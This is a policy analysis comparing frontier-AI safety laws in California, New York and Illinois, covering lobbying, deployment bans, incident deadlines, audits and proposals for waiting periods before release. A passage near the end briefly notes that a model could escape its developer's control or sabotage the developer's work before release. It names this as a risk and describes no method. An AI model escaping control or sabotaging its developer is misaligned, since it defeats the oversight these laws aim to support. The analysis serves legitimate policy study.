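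Anthropic was the only major frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters. It preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. It praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", meaning SB 1047. It also argued that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety programs and publish less. This is a good argument for a common minimum, but it was also convenient for Anthropic, which was already publishing most of what the bill required.

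OpenAI and Meta were on neither the list of supporters nor the list of opponents, but that doesn't mean they were neutral. OpenAI opposed SB 53, and companies can also lobby through trade associations.

The Chamber of Progress, one of those associations, opposed the bill outright. It argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and that detailed reports would expose business secrets and help attackers. It also objected to a $100 million threshold for computing costs, though the July text had no such threshold.

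The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. Their letters are more informative, because it is possible to compare their requests with the final law:

| Request | Final text |
|---|---|
| Require less detail, and accept summaries in existing model cards | Yes |
| Take away the attorney general's power to redefine who is covered | Yes |
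| Punish false statements only if they are intentional or reckless | Partly, through an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Choose models by their risk and not by the size of their developer | No |
| Let companies redact secrets without justifying it | No |
| Allow more than 15 days when an investigation takes longer | No |
| Give companies 60 days to fix a violation before any penalty | No |

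The associations got much of what they wanted, but they were still asking for changes in September. The legislature moved further from their position on company size when it raised the revenue threshold to $500 million.

### Did lobbying weaken the bill?

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the law was weakened after the tech industry lobbied. The committee wrote that the cuts addressed opponents' concerns, which supports the general point. Trade groups also requested some of the cuts in their letters, such as the cut to the attorney general's power.

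The audits were probably the most important loss, but there is less evidence about why they were removed. They were added to the bill after the associations' July letter and removed before their September one, and in the passages the committee quoted, the associations didn't ask for their removal in either letter. The recorded doubts were that there were too few auditors and no agreed standards, and the committee had tried to address these by delaying the audits until 2030. Someone may have made a stronger case in private, or Wiener may have given up the audits to avoid a second veto. Both explanations are plausible, but the public analyses don't document either.

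## How was New York's law matched to California's, and where do they differ?

New York's legislature passed its own AI safety bill in June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. New York's bill was stricter than SB 53 in several ways, and it would have banned releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to replace its text with one based on SB 53. In the negotiations, they won a few rules stricter than California's.

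### The June 2025 bill

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that both houses passed, classified developers by their spending on computing, while SB 53 uses their revenue. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. A *large developer* had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. Developers had to value their computing at average US cloud prices, so owning chips would not have lowered the figure.

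A spending test covers start-ups that have raised a lot of money but earn little. Startup, the invented developer with $80 million in revenue, trained its model with 2×10^26 operations. If a cloud chip does 10^15 operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, the training run takes about 56 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. The June 2025 bill would have given Startup the same duties as BigLab, but the final RAISE Act gives it only the lighter ones. The final act also covers some models that the spending test would have missed. A model trained with 1.1×10^26 operations would cost about $76 million to train at the same price, too little for the June 2025 bill to cover it, but its developer must now publish a basic report on it.

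The bill also covered some models made by *knowledge distillation*, which means using a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model counted if computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. Legislators included this rule to reach companies like DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models this way (Lapowsky, *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, 2025). One of Lapowsky's sources complained, "They just let China off the hook," when Hochul proposed dropping the rule.

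The rule would probably have had less effect than that, because a company had no duties until it had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models. A company that spent $6 million on each distilled model would have had none until its seventeenth. The rule would have mattered more to BigLab, which would have had to apply its safety duties to small, cheap versions of its best model.

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to adopt a safety and security protocol, publish it with redactions, and send a copy to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. Either office could ask for a version with only the redactions that federal law required. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

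A developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The definition of a safety incident closely resembled the one in SB 1047, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

Cooley describes the original law as also requiring yearly outside audits and protecting whistleblowers. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), both provisions were in the bill Assembly Member Alex Bores introduced, but legislators removed them before the June vote. Bores's office believed New York's labor law already provided most of the protections in the whistleblower section.

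### How the deployment ban would have worked

Under the June 2025 bill, a large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

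Suppose BigLab tests a new model and estimates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that it will help someone carry out a biological attack with at least 100 victims. The ban would have worked like this:

1. BigLab decides for itself whether that risk is reasonable, given its safeguards.
2. If it decides that the risk is reasonable, it makes sure the state has its current protocol and releases the model.
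3. The attorney general hears about the model, asks for the less redacted protocol and concludes that the risk is unreasonable.
4. The attorney general sues. If the court agrees, it can impose a penalty of up to $10 million and order BigLab to withdraw the model.

MultiState describes the ban as covering models that the developer determined to be too dangerous. The text was stricter, because it applied if the release would create an unreasonable risk, so an honest mistake by BigLab would not have been a defense. But BigLab would have been the first to judge the risk, and in most cases the only one to do so.

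The state had to have BigLab's protocol before deployment, but this was not a review period. The protocol could arrive one minute before deployment, and a single protocol could cover many models. BigLab didn't have to tell the state that a release was coming, send in its test results or wait for any length of time. In a review period, a company learns before the release whether the regulator objects. BigLab could not have relied on the attorney general's silence, because the lawsuit could come a year after the release.

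The ban could also have applied to models that no customer had used. The June 2025 bill counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, unless the use was for developing or evaluating models or complying with the law. Before letting its accountants use an unreleased model for ordinary work, BigLab would have needed a protocol and would have had to judge whether the risk was reasonable. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act don't count that use as deployment.

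The bill did not define *unreasonable risk*. The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that this gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* expected later regulation or litigation to settle the meaning. The Reason Foundation's objection is slightly overstated, since a court would have made the final decision. Courts also regularly apply standards of reasonableness to new dangers, for example in negligence cases.

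BigLab still couldn't have known whether 1 in 1,000 was acceptable, whether the model's benefits counted, or whether it mattered that a competitor's model was just as dangerous. If it guessed wrong, it might have had to withdraw a product that its customers already relied on.

### Hochul's proposed rewrite

Both houses of New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, but it did not reach Governor Hochul until December (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She had until December 20 to sign or veto it. Days before the deadline, she proposed replacing the whole text with SB 53's, almost word for word. Lapowsky's two anonymous sources had seen the proposal, and one summed up the message as "Take it or leave it."

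Hochul's version used SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, its 15-day reporting deadline and its $1 million maximum penalty. It had no deployment ban. As Lapowsky pointed out, a company would have to publish the results of its safety tests but could release a model that had failed them.

After the two sides reached an apparent stalemate, legislators won several changes, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). They kept the 72-hour deadline and the requirement that developers report an incident when they reasonably believe one has occurred. Developers would have to describe "in detail" how they handle risks. A new state office would have broader authority than California's, and repeat violations would carry penalties of up to $3 million. The legislators gave up the spending threshold and the deployment ban.

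Bores said the deal proved that SB 53 was "merely a first step", and Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the bill in the Senate, called the result the strongest law in the country. The sponsors had an obvious reason to present the deal as a victory, but their claim is fair as a comparison with SB 53, since most of the remaining differences make New York's law stricter. The law compares much less favorably with their own June bill.

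Hochul signed the June 2025 bill on December 19. In her approval memorandum, the statement a governor can issue when signing a bill, she complained that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", Davis Wright Tremaine reports. She had a point, since the bill defined neither "unreasonable risk" nor the "appropriate safeguards" it required. But the final act doesn't specify how safe a model has to be either. It drops the duties that relied on those terms and is more specific mainly about what a developer has to write.

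The memorandum also described a concession for models that an unrelated company has modified. If such a model was involved in an incident, the original developer could describe the limits of its knowledge in its report (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The final act has no clause on this, though a developer could presumably state those limits anyway.

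### Signing first and amending later

A chapter amendment lets a New York governor sign a bill in exchange for a promise that the legislature will soon pass a second bill changing it. The promise is informal and, as far as the watchdog group Reinvent Albany knows, not legally binding (*Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"*, 2023). If legislators had broken their promise on the RAISE Act, the June 2025 bill would have remained law, with its deployment ban and $30 million penalties.

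Bores introduced the agreed text in the Assembly on January 6, 2026 (New York State Assembly, 2026). The Senate passed its identical bill, S 8828, on January 28, the Assembly passed it on March 11, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). S 8828 repealed the June text, replaced it, and set a start date of January 1, 2027.

The June 2025 bill was due to take effect 90 days after it became law. Counting from December 19, that was March 19, eight days before Hochul signed the replacement. On a plain reading, New York had a deployment ban in force for about a week. This probably made no practical difference, since both houses had already passed the replacement. But the delay illustrates the legal confusion that, according to Reinvent Albany, state leaders want to avoid by having chapter amendments signed as soon as possible.

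### Why Hochul wanted a match

Hochul gave uniformity as her reason, saying the law built on California's, "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025)). She also complained that the federal government was lagging behind (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy" and giving companies clearer expectations across state lines. Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

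Matching the two laws means BigLab can write one framework, and one report per model, for both states. If New York had kept its June 2025 bill, BigLab would have had to assess each model against two definitions of disaster, and a distilled model could have been a frontier model in New York but not in California.

President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, eight days before Hochul signed the bill. In it, he told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" and complained of "50 discordant" state standards. Davis Wright Tremaine expected the federal government to argue, among other things, that different state rules burden interstate commerce and that making companies publish safety documents is unconstitutional compelled speech. Matching California weakens the first argument because the two laws are nearly identical, but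 it doesn't affect the second because both laws require companies to publish such documents.

The order alone can't have prompted Hochul's rewrite, because Lapowsky reported the proposal when Trump had announced the order but apparently not yet signed it. Berman and Oberfield saw Hochul's signature as defiance of Trump, and it may have been, but the law she signed was milder than the bill her legislature had passed.

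Industry pressure is the other common explanation. The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025, according to Lapowsky. The same week Lapowsky reported the rewrite, Leading the Future, a political committee funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, ran an attack ad against Bores, who was running for Congress. One source's "gut reaction" was that the committee had scared Hochul.

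That is a guess by someone who disliked the proposal. Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations affect her decisions, and Bores himself had held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for her campaign. Lapowsky's sources also said the rewrite went further than Tech:NYC wanted, since the group preferred some of the June bill's wording to SB 53's. So Hochul wasn't simply adopting the local industry's requests. The final law is closer to what the funders of the lobbying wanted, but there is no direct evidence of what changed her mind.

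A second enforcer matters more than one of Lapowsky's sources suggested. The source saw little difference between signing Hochul's version and vetoing the bill, because the companies already had to follow SB 53 in California. But New York's attorney general will be able to sue without waiting for California's, and New York's law would remain if California weakened or repealed its own.

### The three texts compared

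| | June 2025 bill | Final RAISE Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing, or a distilled model costing over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Who has the full duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
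| Deployment ban | Yes, for an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No | No |
| Framework | Safety and security protocol, with a copy to the state | Frontier AI framework describing "in detail" how the developer "handles" ten topics | Frontier AI framework describing how the developer "approaches" the same ten topics |
| Report with each release | No | Yes | Yes |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
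| Administering body | Attorney general and Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | New office in DFS | Cal OES |
| Power to write rules | None | Broad | Only to accept federal incident rules |
| Ownership disclosure | No | Yes | No |
| Fees | None | A share of the office's costs | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
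| Court order to stop a violation | Yes | Not in the act | Not for these duties |

Matching SB 53 made New York's law stricter in some respects. It added three requirements that were not in the June 2025 bill: a transparency report on each model, regular summaries of internal use, and duties for smaller frontier developers. It also lowered the harm threshold from 100 casualties to more than 50.

The last row shows what may be the biggest loss apart from the ban itself. A judge's order can stop a company with $2 billion in revenue that could otherwise pay a $10 million penalty and carry on. Under the final act's section on violations, the attorney general can seek only money, although other state laws remain available.

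### Which differences would change what a company does?

The reporting deadline is probably the most important difference. Once BigLab has reported an incident to New York on the third day, it has little reason to wait until the fifteenth to report it to California, and it might later have to explain the delay to Cal OES. New York's deadline could therefore become the effective deadline in both states. BigLab will also need people on call, including on weekends, who can tell a software bug from a critical safety incident, and Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to prepare for this. But the two laws define these incidents identically, so the shorter deadline won't require companies to report events like the Hugging Face breach if they fall outside the definition.

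**The disclosure statement** creates a new way to break the law. A large developer must renew it every two years, and sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially. If BigLab let its statement lapse, it would break the law by continuing to run a model it had released legally the year before.

In its statement, a private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded company must list only owners of at least 50%. If BigLab is private, it has to name an investor with an 8% stake and another who sold a 6% stake two years ago, but it doesn't have to name either if it is public. Federal securities rules already make large shareholders of public companies disclose their stakes, which may explain the difference. The office's public list of developers will leave out their contact details, but the act doesn't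 make clear whether it will include the owners.

The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, an amount BigLab takes in as revenue within two hours. The attorney general might also argue that a missing statement counts as failing to send the state a required document, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

The fees could exceed the fines. The act requires large developers to cover the office's costs in pro rata shares, but it specifies neither a budget nor a formula. If the office cost $5 million a year and five developers paid equally, each would owe $1 million annually, the same as the maximum penalty for a first violation, even if it followed every rule.

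**The penalties** differ less than they seem to. Suppose BigLab breaks the same promise in its framework with three models in a row, and a court treats each as one violation. The maximum total penalty is $3 million under SB 53 and $7 million under the final RAISE Act, compared with $70 million under the June 2025 bill. In the earlier example, BigLab earned about $7.7 million by skipping two weeks of promised tests. One maximum penalty under the June 2025 bill would have exceeded that gain, while one under each of the two enacted laws would total only $2 million.

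New York's law is less predictable because the DFS office can add reporting and publication duties through rulemaking, without another legislative vote. A company therefore can't assume that documents that satisfy California will always satisfy New York. From 2028, the office must also publish a yearly report recommending any changes to the act.

The laws also treat **federal contracts** differently. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, according to the enacted text of *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (California Legislature, 2025). New York's act has no such exception. If a defense contract barred BigLab from telling state officials about a model, California would excuse BigLab from reporting an incident involving that model. In New York, BigLab would have to argue that federal law overrides the state's. The right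 to redact for national security wouldn't help, because it covers only documents that a developer publishes.

### Accepting federal rules for incident reports

Both laws let a state agency accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own. The procedure has several steps:

1. The agency (Cal OES or the DFS office) adopts a regulation naming a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its reporting standards must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
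2. A developer that wants to use the federal rule declares this to the agency.
3. As long as the developer meets the federal standard, the state treats it as having met the state's reporting duty.
4. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates the state law.
5. If the federal rule stops being equivalent, the agency must withdraw its regulation.

Under the fourth step, a developer that chooses this route could owe a state penalty for not following federal guidance, even though such guidance is often voluntary. The developer can leave this route by revoking its declaration, and the ordinary state deadline then applies again.

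The two states may not accept the same federal rules. Suppose a federal agency required incident reports within ten days. Cal OES could accept that rule if the rest of it was equivalent, since ten days is stricter than California's 15, but the DFS office would probably have to refuse it because New York requires reports within 72 hours. BigLab could then meet California's requirement by reporting only to the federal agency, but would still have to report to New York within 72 hours.

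These clauses cover only incident reporting. A developer would still need a framework and transparency reports even if a federal law required nearly identical documents. The state also chooses whether to accept a federal rule, unlike in *preemption*, where federal law overrides state law whether or not the state agrees. Cooley noted in spring 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to preempt state AI laws, but that both states' laws would remain in force until Congress or the courts acted.

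### What Illinois added

On July 6, 2026, Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Arnold and Llerena found that it defines a critical safety incident the same way California and New York do. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the act also has the same exclusions from catastrophic risk. As in the other two states, the framework must cover ten topics.

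Illinois took other parts from one state or the other. It requires large developers to file disclosure statements with the state, as New York does (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)). Like California, it has confidential reporting channels and protections for employees who raise safety concerns (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026)).

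The new element is a yearly independent audit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives the main terms:

- From January 1, 2028, every large frontier developer must undergo an audit each year by an independent third party.
- The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.
- Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.
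- The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report.
- It must give the full report to the state agency and the Illinois attorney general if they ask for it.

Law firms describe the audit differently. Crowell & Moring says the auditor examines the risks of models and the safeguards against them, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an audit of the developer's compliance. An auditor who checks only compliance could approve a company that fully followed a very weak framework, while one who examines risks might have to report the weakness.

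Illinois's audits will start two years earlier than the ones California's legislature dropped would have. They may help the other two states, because a company that publishes one framework for all three will have an auditor checking the same promises that California and New York enforce. California and New York officials can read the published summary, but the law gives only Illinois officials the right to ask for the full report.

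The audits are annual and aren't required before each release, so they don't create a review period. A developer could release several models between two audits.

Most of SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as the RAISE Act, and its framework duty and audits follow a year later, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine. Legislators estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market. Dougherty (2026) describes their laws as a state-driven national standard, while Levi and colleagues call them an "emerging patchwork". The three states' definitions of the risks and incidents now match closely, but New York and Illinois each copied the existing model and added duties of their own, as a fourth state could.

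## Why does neither law make a developer wait before release?

Neither legislature is known to have explained why its law requires no wait. The main drafts of SB 53, New York's June 2025 bill and the final RAISE Act all let a developer release a model without a review period. So did SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed thirteen late changes to SB 53, none of which involved a waiting period. In a letter the committee quoted, trade associations objected to penalties, deadlines and redactions but not to a wait. They would surely have objected to one if legislators had been discussing it.

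These documents therefore contain no sign that either state considered a review period. Someone could still have proposed one at a hearing or in private, especially in New York, where Hochul and the legislators negotiated the final text out of public view. Supporters of the laws did explain why they preferred disclosure in general. The other reasons below are inferences from how the two laws work.

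### Gathering evidence before writing rules

Among supporters of this approach, Brookings describes SB 53 as a way to produce information for future oversight without directly constraining model development. AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which supported both laws, gives a fuller explanation in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company could see that AI might one day help make biological weapons or misbehave on its own, but not what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork while missing the most important dangers. Anthropic therefore backed transparency, hoping the resulting evidence would let legislators write more precise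 rules later.

This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a waiting period doesn't require any. A legislature could require BigLab, the hypothetical large developer, to publish its transparency report 30 days before release without setting any safety standard, and the state would get the same evidence a month earlier.

The argument also weakens as evidence of the risks accumulates. Amodei now thinks that "the risks are clearly here" and that it is time to go beyond transparency. He wants mandatory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe airplane. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he also wanted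 President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require such testing.

### On what grounds could an official object?

A review period is useful mainly if the regulator has grounds to object, and neither state has decided how much risk is too much. This may help explain why neither law requires a wait, though no legislator is known to have given this reason. The deployment ban that was dropped from New York's bill had the same problem, since the bill never defined "unreasonable risk".

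There is not yet a scientific standard for blocking releases that legislators could copy. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that contested judgment calls about blocking releases are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for governing frontier AI was much more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure risk, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessing.

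An official could still start with the developer's own framework. If BigLab has promised that two outside groups will test every model, the official could check whether they did without any advanced science. An official with a checklist could also have asked OpenAI about its missing risk tiers before it released GPT-5.6. This kind of review would catch broken promises and incomplete reports, but not a developer that had promised very little.

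Lifland would go further and let the government block releases, despite "many huge problems" with such a power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities. This argument is more convincing when a model is plainly dangerous than when the decision is close, because government officials could then easily be wrong too.

### Who would do the reviewing?

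Neither state set up an office that could test frontier models, and New York's AI office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026. Without staff who can evaluate a model, a 30-day review would mostly just delay its release. Avoiding that delay would be a reasonable motive for a legislature, but this too is an inference.

Cal OES has some expertise. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since moved there from the University of Oxford. But one policy researcher can't run laboratory-grade tests of whether a model helps with a pathogen. Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

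The lack of staff is a weak reason on its own, since an office's staffing depends on the work a legislature gives it. New York already charges large developers for its office's costs and could charge them for reviewers too. A state could also let others do the testing. Under Amodei's June proposal, evaluators could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. Money would help less with the shortage of experienced evaluators, at least in the short run.

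### The cost of delay

California's leaders worried openly about holding back the AI industry. Newsom warned in his veto message that SB 1047 might curtail innovation, and the committee called SB 53 "very light-touch". Wiener told the committee that SB 53 would help California show that "safety does not stifle success".

A wait could cost a developer far more than any penalty in the two laws. In an earlier example, BigLab's next model would bring in $200 million a year. A 30-day wait would postpone about $16 million in revenue, and a 90-day wait would postpone about $49 million. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million in both states. Customers would also have to wait, including security teams that want to use the new model to find flaws in their own software.

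Developers also worry about falling behind. When Anthropic postponed training its next model in November 2026, Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). He reasoned that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months (summarized in Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

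A wait before release would reduce that lead less than those numbers suggest. It would delay sales, but BigLab's researchers could keep working on the next model. Competitors subject to the same law would also have to wait, so the companies' ranking would probably stay much the same. A company that ignored the law, such as a foreign developer that posts its models online, would gain the most.

Developers would also have little reason to relocate to avoid a required wait if it had the same scope as the RAISE Act, which covers models that developers deploy in New York even if they built them elsewhere. A company that left the state would still have to comply unless it gave up its New York customers.

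### Blocking a product sold nationwide

If New York objected to BigLab's new model, BigLab could try to keep it away from New Yorkers while selling it elsewhere, which is difficult for software that anyone can reach over the internet, or it could hold the model back everywhere. If BigLab held it back everywhere, an official in one state would in effect have decided for the whole country.

If a state required a wait before release, a developer would probably sue, arguing that the state was placing too heavy a burden on interstate commerce. The federal government might join in, since Trump's December 2025 order told agencies to challenge state AI laws. Disclosure laws carry their own legal risks, but they are easier to defend against this argument because they let the sale go ahead. Legislators may well have had this in mind, though there is no direct evidence that this is why neither law includes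 a wait.

The state might still win a legal challenge. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though almost all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states. A required wait that treated developers from every state alike might survive for similar reasons. But a court might be more skeptical of an official who blocked one company's product than of a general rule about how pigs are confined.

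Congress could override the states or leave them free to act. Amodei favors a federal law that is "a floor rather than a ceiling" and would let states go further in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

### The case for a wait

A report published at release can't prevent harm from that release. Suppose BigLab releases a model to customers at 10:00 and discloses at the same time that its safeguards stop only half of attempts to get help with a biological weapon. A biologist who reads the report at noon may be horrified, but customers will already have had access for two hours.

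The case for a wait is much stronger when BigLab posts a model's weights for anyone to download, because it can't recall the copies. If customers reach the model through BigLab's own servers, BigLab can switch it off the same day, so even a late warning is useful. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers publish their disclosures at the same time as they release either kind of model.

A wait can help even if no official objects. If a hospital learned a month before release that a new model was unusually good at breaking into a certain kind of software, it could update its systems before attackers had the model. Outside experts could also use the month to find mistakes in BigLab's report, which the company could correct before anyone relied on it.

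A wait would also give developers a much stronger reason to file complete reports. Under the present laws, BigLab can publish an incomplete report, release the model and perhaps pay a penalty later. If the waiting period began only once the report was complete, each day the report remained incomplete would postpone about $550,000 in revenue. BigLab would probably complete it quickly, without a lawsuit.

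However, a month may be too short to reveal much. Some dangers become visible only after millions of people have tried things no tester thought of. A developer that had passed a review might also use it as evidence that its model was safe.

### Risks that arise before release

A wait before release would not protect against dangers that arise while only the developer's staff are using a model. The committee thought these dangers might be the most serious. One of the two models involved in the Hugging Face breach, for example, was unreleased, so a wait that began when OpenAI asked to release it would have started too late to prevent the attack.

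If a company never releases a model, a review period tied to release never begins, however widely its staff use the model. This problem was growing in late 2026. Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release.

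A badly designed waiting period might increase the risks of using a model inside the company. BigLab's staff could spend an extra 30 or 90 days using the finished model to write software and design its successor before customers and independent researchers, who often notice problems that a developer missed, could examine it.

A model can escape its developer's control or sabotage the developer's work long before release, but a stranger usually can't use it to make a weapon until the developer releases it or someone steals it. A waiting period before release could therefore help with weapons, even though it would miss much of the danger from escape and sabotage. A legislature worried about both could start a separate clock when a company first uses a model extensively in-house.

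### What if Gemini 4 had needed a review?

Google released two models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon, three weeks apart in autumn 2026. Suppose both had counted as new frontier models under a law with a review period, and Google had notified the regulator of each model on its actual release date.

| Model | Actual release | Release after a 30-day window | Release after a 90-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
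| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 28, 2026 | November 27, 2026 | January 26, 2027 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | November 18, 2026 | December 18, 2026 | February 16, 2027 |

The two reviews would have overlapped for nine days with the shorter window and 69 days with the longer one. If Google kept releasing a model every three weeks, the regulator would be reviewing four or five Google models at any time under a 90-day window, in addition to other companies' models.

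Google could have reduced the delay by notifying the regulator earlier. If Neon was ready for review on November 4, for example, a 30-day window would have ended on December 4, only 16 days after the actual release. How early a company could file would depend on how finished the law required the model to be. Developers often keep adjusting a model and its safeguards until just before release, and a regulator wouldn't want to approve a model that then changed.

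For each model, a reviewer would need to:

1. Check that the transparency report was complete and that Google had done the assessments it promised in its framework.
2. Get the finished model and the detailed test results, which neither law requires a developer to hand over before release.
3. Repeat the most important tests, such as those for help with biological weapons, and try to get around the safeguards.
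4. Decide whether any problem was serious enough to justify an objection, explain it to Google and consider Google's answer.
5. Decide whether any changes Google made in response needed a fresh review.

A few people could probably do the first step in several days, even without much technical training. The third step needs specialists and computing power, and it could easily take most of a 30-day window. When Neon arrived, the Carbon review would have been on its 21st day, and the reviewers might have been arguing with Google about their findings. They could save time by testing only what Neon did differently, but they would first have to find out what that was.

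A 30-day window therefore seems long enough for checking documents but barely long enough for independent testing. A 90-day window would give testers enough time to test one model properly, but at this rate of release they would usually have more than one to test at once.

### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlined a federal law that would include a different kind of wait. A company that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait before using it to make future frontier models more capable. Amodei suggested an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could increase substantially.

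Amodei is trying to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help build better models, and those help build still better ones. People have used AI for parts of this work for years, but he fears that models may soon be able to build their successors with no human involvement or understanding. A required wait would add a pause to each round.

Suppose BigLab finishes training a much stronger model on March 1, 2027. Under a 60-day version of Amodei's rule, its researchers couldn't use the model to improve the next one until April 30, but the rule wouldn't by itself stop BigLab from selling the model to the public on March 2. Under a 60-day review period before release, BigLab could start using the model to improve the next one on March 2 but couldn't sell the new model until the end of April at the earliest.

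| | Wait before public release | Amodei's wait |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must postpone | Giving the model to customers | Using the model to make future models more capable |
| Main purpose | Letting a regulator or the public find problems first | Slowing the rate at which AI improves AI |
| Does an official have to judge the model? | Yes, if the regulator can object | Not for the wait itself |
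| Does it affect a model that is never released? | No | Yes |

Amodei's wait does not require anyone to find grounds for an objection, because it applies whether or not anyone thinks the model is dangerous. But it would be harder to enforce, because the public can see when a company releases a model, whereas an inspector would need access to the company's internal systems to find out whether a researcher had asked the new model for advice about training the next one. It is also unclear how the rule would apply if BigLab sold the model on March 2 and a rival used it to improve its own model.

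Amodei also wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but under a separate part of the law. It could stop a commercial release, or internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the wait. According to Parekh, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety and security work can continue. The recommended wait is 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep pace with competitors. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the period, and that only a legal mandate could make every company comply.

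Even the longer wait might not delay AI progress much. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, used its own model of AI progress to study a 60-to-90-day wait. Its median estimate was that the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland described both figures as highly uncertain and recommended a longer wait.

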